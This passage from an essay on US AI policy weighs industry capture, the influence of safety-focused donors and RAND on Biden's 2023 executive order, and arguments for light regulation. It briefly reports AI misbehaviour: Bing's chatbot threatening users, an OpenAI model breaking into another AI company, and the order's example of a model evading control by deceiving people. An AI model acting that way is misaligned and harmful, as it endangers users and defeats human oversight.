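The channels reinforce one another. Companies know much more than officials about what their models can do, and they choose what to publish. One interviewee cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed much less than it had about earlier models. A company can then suggest how to think about the problem, for instance by arguing that regulation would help China win an arms race, and offer its own safety policy as a template. A think-tank executive worried that Anthropic's safety policy and the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 were in effect setting the agenda for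 regulation.

Interviewees also described private dinners, briefings and panels, and one said that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. When a trade association repeats a large member's position, officials may take it for the industry consensus. The discussion often turns technical, which also favours the companies. The former congressional staffer compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Many of the academics officials might ask for a second opinion depend on the same companies for funding or computing power.

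All of this can happen without bribery or even dishonesty. The same staffer pointed out that a company can promote academics who already agree with it instead of paying others to change their minds.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) explains how control over information can also delay regulation. Companies hold much of the evidence about the risks of their models. If officials wait for better evidence before requiring any disclosure, the companies can determine how long the wait lasts. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

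Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence to those that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies once made. They also found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. But they warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of the same campaign.

The interview counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. A bigger problem for Public Citizen is that most of the interviewees did not believe industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though Biden's reporting requirement was still in force at the time and some might answer differently today. Most of them feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three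 talked about companies using regulation against their competitors.

Birhane and colleagues reached a much more alarming conclusion two years later and said that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They reviewed 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and recorded 249 instances of 27 tactics. The most common justification they found was that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues' list of tactics is very broad. It includes hyping a product, breaking existing law, and governments adopting the industry's framing, which officials might do because they independently agree with it. The labelling was also difficult. Before the researchers discussed their disagreements, the two people who read each article had chosen exactly the same tactics in 21 cases and had no tactic in common in 35. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs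 or what causes it.

### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

Most of the influence that Wei and colleagues describe happens in private, but congressional hearings are public. Leach studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony, and grouped the statements by theme. Industry witnesses promoted three beliefs that senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies have to lead in AI to protect American values. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

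The best example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that future AI tools might help with climate change and cancer, but that current ones could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. Blumenthal also dismissed a pause in AI development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen".

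Other examples are weaker. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, as saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have taken it from Dally. Likewise, Senator Chris Coons worried at the first hearing about AI that promotes Chinese values, long before the chief executive of a deepfake-detection company warned against Chinese-style regulation at the fifth. Senators and executives may have shared assumptions that were common in Washington by then.

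The witness list was also less one-sided than Leach suggests. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and at one point puts the share at ten out of sixteen. But the paper's appendix lists 21 people, of whom eight belong only to the industry category. The count reaches ten only if it includes Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who have called for stricter rules. The last hearing was devoted to current and former insiders, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

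Civil-society groups were still barely represented. David Evan Harris, who advised a Californian initiative on technology and democracy, was the only witness from such a group, and nobody spoke for a union or a civil-rights organisation.

The subcommittee's leaders still wanted to regulate the industry after the hearings. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced models. Congress never passed the proposal, but it suggests that the two senators did not think regulation was futile.

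### Objections and replies

Lobbying reports name a subject but don't show which side the client is on. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes this point about the third-quarter figures and adds that spending does not prove success. Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls that quarter, though Anthropic has long wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia has wanted looser ones.

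Public Citizen counts lobbyists for both companies in the corporate share, along with those for Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, which are among the largest clients. A film studio that lobbied to make AI developers pay for copyrighted material would also raise the corporate share, even though it was asking for more regulation.

Critics of the industry can reply that the imbalance matters whatever each client wants, because officials have limited time and spend most of it with businesses. They can also point to the trade associations, since a congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. This is a fair reply for the Chamber of Commerce, but someone would have to look up what the other thousand clients asked for to know whether it applies to them.

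The timing of AI lobbying also counts against this view. From 2020 to 2022 lobbying was flat, and the federal government imposed no duties on frontier developers. Lobbying rose sharply in 2023, the year Biden imposed one. Companies may have needed few lobbyists in the early years because nobody was threatening to regulate them. If so, lobbying grows in response to the threat of regulation, and a record quarter may show that companies are worried rather than winning. Steinhauser likewise told POGO that companies are spending so much because Americans are demanding accountability and regulation.

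Companies also disagree with one another, and those that spend the most on lobbying do not always get their way. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. In the same quarter, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its two newest models.

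Those who believe in capture can answer that an industry may get the policy it wants even if one member suffers a temporary setback, and that voluntary promises replaced the order after 18 days. They are also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large developer may want the law to require what it already does, since this costs the developer little and forces competitors to spend more. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

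Some sceptics of regulation also worry about capture, but see it as a reason for caution about regulating AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI will turn to the dominant companies for expertise and end up with rules that serve them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, but that a central AI regulator would attract many other interests, such as lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies, which could try to use it to protect themselves from AI.

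If both weak and strict rules count as signs of capture, the theory fits any outcome. To avoid this, its supporters have to specify what the companies wanted and then trace how they got it.

An official who believes that AI will cure diseases and that China is close behind has reasons to regulate lightly even without OpenAI's influence. The interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a policy goes against the public interest. Supporters of the capture theory say that companies supply officials' reasons through agenda-setting, and officials come to hold them sincerely. That is plausible, but an official who learned an argument from a company is hard to distinguish from one who arrived at it alone. The difference should show when an official's stated reasons support a policy that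 goes against the companies' interests.

### What the view predicts

If companies set the policy, officials should drop or soften a measure when leading developers object, even if the administration had already decided it was needed. Independent groups should get what they ask for only when a major company wants it too or doesn't much mind.

The other views lead to different expectations. If light regulation is a considered choice, officials should stand by their decisions when companies complain. If safety groups have influence, some of their proposals should succeed even when the whole industry opposes them. If institutions matter most, the industry's favourite bills should stall in Congress about as often as the safety groups' bills.

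Several events in 2026 fit the capture theory, including the calls that stopped Trump from signing a testing order in May and the companies' part in drafting the September accord. Evidence that written comments from nonprofits have little effect on policy would also support the theory.

Chip controls don't fit the view that industry sets the policy well, since they have cost Nvidia sales in China since 2022 and have continued despite its objections. Senator Ted Cruz's failed attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI doesn't fit it well either, because much of the industry wanted a single national policy. Trump then pursued a similar aim by executive order. Industry influence may therefore explain the White House's decisions better than those of Congress, since a company needs to persuade only a few people in the White House.

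## The view that safety groups have had real influence, or too much

Two camps of observers who otherwise agree on little conclude from the same decade that officials did listen to independent safety groups, at least under Biden. Some of them think officials listened far too much.

Some people in or near the safety groups count the Biden years as a success. In March 2023 the government had no policy aimed specifically at frontier models. By early November, Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department, and his administration had announced an institute to test such models. Donors seem pleased too. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page written to encourage donations, reports that everyone who completed the fellowship at Horizon, which places technical experts in government, went on to work in policy or public service.

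Critics of the safety groups describe a well-funded network of "doomers", an unfriendly name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would suit it. Critics say a few donors fund research groups that worry about catastrophic risk, and these groups supply government offices with staff and advice. In their account, those staff then write rules against dangers that may never appear, and the rules favour large developers that can afford to comply, including Anthropic, in which one of the main donors invested.

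Some critics on the left accept most of this account but worry instead that talk of distant catastrophes distracts Congress from discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes.

### Fellows, foundations and RAND

Much of the evidence for the critics' argument goes back to two investigations that Politico published in late 2023. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the first for Fortune. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. (It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.)

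The fellows were well placed to influence AI policy. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was working on AI legislation with three other senators, and each of the three had a fellow who handled AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced models and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. These placements were legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people they lend to the government.

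Horizon, which ran the fellowship, was founded to help officials who had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Its placements last one or two years. Open Philanthropy provided its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, includes a reply from Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine, who said that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the funder had a say in choosing or placing fellows. The article also quotes the AI researcher Deborah Raji, who thought that licensing would entrench a few large companies.

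Lazzaro goes too far in calling the operation covert. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, published the cost of the programme, including $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellows, in *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, though a senator's constituents would have had no particular reason to look there.

People worried about catastrophe were not the only ones to use this method. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a large investor in AI, had indirectly paid staff at the White House science office. A dozen fellows is also a small number compared with the AI lobbyists Public Citizen counted, though one fellow inside a senator's office may have as much influence as many lobbyists outside it. None of the four senators got a law on frontier models through Congress.

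Politico's second and more damaging investigation, in December, covered the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s. According to Politico, RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts for Executive Order 14110, especially for section 4, which contains the duty to report. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged helping with the order, and a spokesman described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz set out these details in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and demanded to know exactly what RAND had done. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND's spokesman also defended its role as ordinary work for an organisation that exists to do research and share it.

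Much of Cruz's letter is about money. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in spring 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion. It gave another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Matheny had also served on the trust that oversees Anthropic. Cruz wrote as if Matheny were still a member, but he had stepped down nine months earlier, in December 2023. Cruz also argued that the order was a plan to control speech. This argument is much weaker, because the order's reporting section sets no rules about what a model may output.

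Matheny's career best illustrates the network that critics describe. He founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He then joined the Biden White House and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Moskovitz had meanwhile invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

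But the same documents show that the government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so taxpayers rather than donors paid him. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

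RAND is also an awkward example of an outside group. It runs four research centres for the federal government, and both Matheny and Jeff Alstott, who led its AI work, had recently worked in the White House. Officials may have listened to them more as former colleagues than as advocates.

### Letters, meetings and promises

The public campaign began on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on companies to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

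No government imposed a moratorium and no major developer announced a pause. At the end of May, the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) that there was "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". The six months the letter had proposed for a pause were over by September, when MIT Technology Review published *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023).

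The letter also contained a list of policies that drew much less attention. In April the Future of Life Institute expanded the list into seven requests in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). It wanted accredited outside auditors to certify powerful models before release, and developers to complete a risk assessment before they could use large amounts of computing power. It also asked for a national AI agency with enforcement powers, strict liability for harm, protection against model leaks, money for safety research and standards for labelling AI-generated content. Strict liability would make a developer pay for damage even if nobody could show it had been careless.

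On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a second public statement, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement recommended no particular policy, but the Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) proposed a licensing system in which developers would have to prove that a powerful model was fit for use.

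The White House met the companies first, when Vice President Kamala Harris saw the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May. It described the meeting as part of a wider effort that would include advocates and civil-rights organisations (White House, 2023). Union leaders had their meeting on 30 June and raised the effects of AI on jobs, health and privacy (White House, 2023).

On 12 July, Harris met consumer, labour and civil-rights leaders. She rejected a "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* reported that the discussion covered fraud and faked media, among other risks. Participants praised the meeting in theGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), and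 Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, was glad that officials felt the urgency. Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, began her remarks by noting how little time they had, according to her organisation's *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (2023).

Nine days later, seven companies announced their voluntary commitments. What the groups told Harris on 12 July can hardly have changed commitments so close to completion, but some of them resembled what safety groups had wanted since spring. The companies agreed to include outside experts in testing before release, guard their models against theft and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. That same month, CNAS (2023) called for risk assessments before both training and release in a submission to the White House science office.

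Another campaigner, Miotti (2023), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called voluntary commitments an inappropriate response to the risk of extinction in the paper *Taking control*. Miotti wanted a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* had promised further action, through an executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation.

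### The order and its duty to report

The order was issued on 30 October. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, by the congressional analysts Harris and Jaikaran (2024), lists more than 100 tasks, from enforcing civil rights to recruiting technical staff, for over 50 federal bodies.

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from companies to find out whether industry can meet the country's defence needs. The act gives a president no obvious way to license a model or forbid its release, which helps explain why the requirement went no further.

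The order, as printed in the Federal Register, applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples of such models was a model that could escape human control by deceiving people. Few officials would have put that fear in a presidential order five years earlier.

Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition, the amount of computing used in training decided which models counted. The order set the main threshold at 10^26 operations. It set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mostly on biological sequences such as DNA, because even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen.

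Developers above the threshold had to report:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous, and any steps taken in response

Until NIST published guidance on testing, the third item covered any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software attacks, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The section required companies to report test results but did not require them to run tests.

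Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, so the threshold would cover sites that could train a reportable model within weeks.

### How much of it came from RAND

*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), presented to Congress in June, proposed that companies report large clusters and any training run above 10^26 operations. The order issued four months later contained similar reporting requirements and the same threshold. Together with the reports of written drafts, this is the strongest evidence that an outside research body influenced a binding federal duty on AI developers.

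This evidence is not conclusive. Matheny had left the White House only a year before and may have been repeating a figure officials already had in mind. The figure was also easy for companies to accept, since no known model had reached it.

Cruz claimed incorrectly that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott (2023) had made to the Senate in September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine frontier models before training, during it and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. The government could then hold back a model until its developer had fixed any problems. The order included neither the assessments nor the power to hold back a model, and relied on companies' accounts of their own tests.

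The order weakened other requests. Alstott wanted developers to maintain proper security, but the order required them only to describe what security they had. He suggested mandatory reporting for clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, and Matheny had suggested 1,000, but the order's threshold was equivalent to tens of thousands of the best chips then on sale. The order followed RAND's requests on synthetic DNA more closely, telling agencies to develop a screening system and to require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that used it.

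RAND therefore seems to have had more influence on how the government would gather information than on whether it would control AI. An administration captured by people who feared human extinction would presumably have wanted the power to stop a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute wanted more than the order provided, and five days before Biden signed it, the institute and the youth group Encode Justice had published another open letter, this one calling for licensing.

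### What the groups asked for and what they got

Many civil-rights groups and unions wanted the White House to turn its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into binding requirements. Unions also wanted workers to have a say in how employers use AI. The table lists these requests beside those of the safety groups and tracks each through the five levels of response.

| Request | Access and acknowledgement | Adopted? | Legal force? | Did it last after January 2025? |
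|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (Future of Life Institute) | Wide public attention | No | No | No |
| Reports on large training runs and clusters (RAND) | RAND supplied drafts | Yes | Yes, on developers | No |
| Outside assessment before release (Future of Life Institute, RAND) | RAND supplied drafts | Only as voluntary testing | No | Voluntary testing continued |
| Identity checks on buyers of computing power (RAND, CNAS) | RAND testified; CNAS sent comments | In part, for foreign customers | No; Commerce proposed a rule but did not finish it | No finished rule to keep |
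| Screening of synthetic DNA (RAND) | RAND testified | In part | Through conditions on research money | Trump ordered a revision |
| National AI agency (Future of Life Institute) | The public letter and policy paper | A testing institute | No power over developers | Yes, under new names |
| Strict liability for developers (Future of Life Institute) | The public letter and policy paper | No | No | No |
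| Binding protection against discrimination (civil-rights groups) | Meeting with Harris; a principle in the order | In part | On federal agencies' own use of AI | Trump's officials replaced it and kept some checks |
| A say for workers (unions) | Two meetings; a principle in the order | As advice to employers | No | The order behind it ended |

Civil-rights groups and unions had the most visible access. Their main gain came in March 2024, when the White House budget office told agencies to test AI systems for discrimination before using them in decisions that affected people's rights. This requirement applied to a benefits office but not to a company selling the same software to a private landlord. Safety researchers were less visible at White House meetings, but the only new duty on developers reflected their concerns.

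The number of meetings a group gets may be a poor measure of its influence. Safety groups did not necessarily push the civil-rights agenda aside, because the administration could pursue both agendas and to some extent did. Biden could legally instruct federal agencies and collect information from companies, but much of what safety and civil-rights groups wanted beyond that required Congress to act.

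### The institute and its consortium

The AI Safety Institute gave outsiders a more regular way to take part. In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 200 organisations to help the institute develop tests and guidelines. Its members included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, universities, and nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

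Each member of the consortium, whether a company or a nonprofit, signed a research agreement with NIST and offered expertise, data or tools. In return, members could join working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and detecting AI-generated content, and see how the government's thinking was developing. They had no vote on what NIST published and no power over any developer, and membership did not entitle nonprofits to examine unreleased models.

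Jobs inside the institute probably mattered more. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety, which let him help decide what the government tested for. Christiano had founded the research group from which METR grew, and had long worked on keeping advanced models under human control.

Congress was uneasy about such connections well before Trump returned to office. In December 2023 the House science committee wrote to NIST about how it was carrying out the order and the role that research from groups like RAND would play, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

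### What survived January 2025

Trump put three officials in charge of reviewing what agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the Federal Register. One was David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto and a leading critic of the safety groups. He therefore helped decide which of the groups' gains to keep.

The duty to report had already ended when the order was revoked. In March 2025 NIST asked consortium members to work on reducing "ideological bias", in a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness. In April the budget office replaced its guidance on agencies' use of AI but kept testing and impact assessments for the most consequential uses.

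The Trump administration dropped the language of safety but kept some of the projects, especially those on catastrophic misuse. The testing institute was renamed but kept this part of its job. In May, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the system for screening synthetic DNA, and his AI Action Plan in July called for federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen.

This is better than the safety groups might have expected from an administration whose AI adviser mocked them. But it is weak evidence that they influenced the administration, since officials who care about terrorism and China have their own reasons to test models for weapons knowledge.

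Chip controls raise the same difficulty. Buchanan was one of the main designers of the 2022 limits on chip sales to China, as the Washington Examiner notes, and those limits outlasted Biden's presidency. If the controls count as the network's work, they are by far its greatest success. But Buchanan says he wanted the United States to lead China in AI, and many defence officials with no connection to Open Philanthropy wanted the same limits.

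### The critics' case moves to the states

By 2026 critics were making a similar complaint about Republican-led states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) tracked the activities of two nonprofits, Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice) and the Secure AI Project, in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. In all three, Republican legislators had introduced bills requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, although Trump opposed state regulation of AI.

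The groups had hired lobbyists in each state before the bills appeared. In Nebraska they used the same law firm and spent nearly $50,000 between January and mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Representative Doug Fiefia, who a few days later introduced a bill that both groups supported. Encode also commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill and sent the results to voters by mass text.

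The newspaper links the groups' funding to the left. Encode has received grants from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the liberal founder of eBay. The Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors, but its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project said that it supports legislators of both parties and that the public's desire for AI safeguards probably explains much of elected officials' interest in the group.

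The records show organised lobbying, which the groups don't deny, but not who approached whom. A legislator who introduces a bill days after a group registers its lobbyists was probably already working on it, perhaps with that group's help. The sums are large for a state legislature but tiny compared with the tens of millions of dollars that the two national AI super PAC networks spent on the 2026 primaries. The sponsors were also Republicans defying a Republican president, and a $10,000 donation to one of them does not easily explain that.

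## The view that light federal regulation is a considered choice

Defenders of light regulation agree that the federal government has put few duties on AI developers, but they think officials heard the safety groups' case and decided that the proposed rules would do more harm than good. The main advocates of this view in government have been Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and David Sacks, who left his post as AI adviser in March 2026 but still co-chairs a White House technology council. Advocates outside government include Andreessen Horowitz and writers at free-market institutes such as R Street, Cato and the American Enterprise Institute.

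In May 2025 Sacks called loss of control over AI and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but thought people were hyping them far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By September 2026 an OpenAI model had broken into another AI company, and Sacks still thought the public mood was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

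This view explains Trump's record better than Biden's, since Biden did put a duty on developers and promised to seek legislation.

### Rules written too early

Opponents of early regulation argue that AI changes faster than agencies can write rules, that nobody can predict which uses will cause harm, and that a bad rule is hard to remove. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that people have historically marvelled at new technologies, from the printing press to video games, then feared them, then restricted them. Agencies are slow to update such rules because rulemaking has become so laborious. The article proposes letting courts adapt general law case by case and keeping new legislation "rare, modest, and general".

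Biden's order offers some support for this argument. About a year after Biden signed it, OpenAI got much better results by letting models use more computing power to answer each question, which didn't count toward the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations. DeepSeek then built a strong model with far fewer training operations than that. But the order also let the Commerce Department change the threshold, and lawmakers who expect to make mistakes can write the same flexibility into any rule or give the rule an expiry date.

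In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Adam Thierer (2025) asked Congress for a pause in AI regulation so that governments could learn before they regulate. Kratsios favours regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. At a September 2025 hearing, he credited a drone programme of this kind with producing the data that aviation regulators needed to write rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. At the same hearing, Senator Ted Cruz announced a bill that would let AI companies request two-year waivers from federal rules if they agreed in writing to limit risks to health and consumers (Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026)). However, a sandbox is useful only where there is a rule to relax, and developers of frontier models face no general federal safety rule.

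Supporters of regulation reply that ignorance is a reason to collect information. Officials can use test results that companies have to report to write better rules or to decide that no rule is needed. Casper and colleagues warned that officials may learn very little from a waiting period if companies can keep those results private. The administration also made it harder for the public to learn by stopping its own testing centre from publishing assessments in June 2026.

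### Who can afford to comply

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. Suppose a safety report costs $1 million a year in staff time. That would be negligible for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would take a tenth of a start-up's $10 million budget. Rules meant to restrain the largest companies could therefore protect them from competition. Kratsios made this argument against differing state laws in January 2026, when he told a House subcommittee that "deep-pocketed" technology companies cope with them best (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*).

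Kratsios's point is a better argument for a single federal law than for no law. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. Biden's reporting requirement covered only the very largest models, and California reserves its heaviest requirements for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither would have applied to a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, though its supplier might have passed on some of the cost of complying.

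The heads of some very large companies don't seem to expect regulation to help them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have frequently urged Trump to keep regulation light, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for some binding rules, so the largest firms are divided.

There is little published evidence on what AI rules would cost American companies. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Thierer relied on two newsletter posts by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, one about California and one about AI legislation across the country.

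The best-known official estimate comes from the European Commission, which calculated in 2021 that its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, and that checking the system could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission's consultants listed the tasks the law would require, estimated how many hours each would take and multiplied by a typical wage. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used the consultants' work to estimate a total cost of €31 billion over five years. The consultants objected that the figures behind this total were for a company that did none of the required work already.

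Both estimates were forecasts, and they covered products such as software for screening job applicants, not frontier models. A few days of paperwork is a large part of the expense for such software. Testing whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons requires scarce specialists, but the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training the model.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside technology suppliers they used, such as advertising and analytics firms. Shortly after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites used about 15% fewer suppliers. They tended to keep the largest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by about 17%. This supports the worry that regulation favors large firms, but the GDPR also applied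 to small companies, and a law limited to a handful of frontier developers might not have the same effect.

### Whether existing law is enough

"Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI", Cruz told the September 2025 hearing. If someone uses a chatbot to commit fraud, prosecutors can charge them with fraud. If an employer's software rejects applicants because of their race, the employer has broken discrimination law. Defenders of light regulation conclude that Congress should legislate only where it finds a gap in existing law.

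The administration has promoted the same approach abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) asks governments to apply their existing rules for each industry and to reserve new regulation for problems those rules can't adequately address. The Group of 20 large economies unanimously endorsed the non-binding principles on 2 September, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). At home, Kratsios told Congress in January that he could see a case for new AI regulation in particular sectors, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*.

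Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further that autumn and called existing laws more than sufficient for AI labs. Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) reports that he based this on his own reading and on what the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had told him. On 4 November he said the government would publish a list of the relevant laws within two weeks. He wanted to reassure the public before "535 legislators" wrote a law that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A day later the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

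Courts have shown that existing law can apply to AI products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself to pursue product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI. Another federal judge, in California, has let a rejected job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which makes software for screening applicants.

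But the Florida case could begin only after a child had died. Safety groups mainly object that the law usually applies after harm has occurred, which is too late if a model helps someone start a pandemic. Damages also deter a company less when the harm could cost far more than the company is worth. And a lawsuit depends on somebody finding out what happened, which is harder when a developer uses a dangerous model only internally.

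How well existing law protects people also depends on officials' willingness to enforce it. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Biased hiring software often falls into that category. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have fewer resources than the government.

Sacks relies especially on product liability. In September 2026 he challenged the leading AI companies to slow down without waiting for government permission, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. He argued that product liability should discipline them, rather than an approval regime. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe had made the same choice and that strict liability for defective software would apply there from 9 December.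 American product liability law varies by state, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

Congress could settle that question by making developers strictly liable, which would grant one of the Future of Life Institute's seven requests from 2023. Sacks and the safety groups may be closer on this point than their language suggests.

### Delay and China

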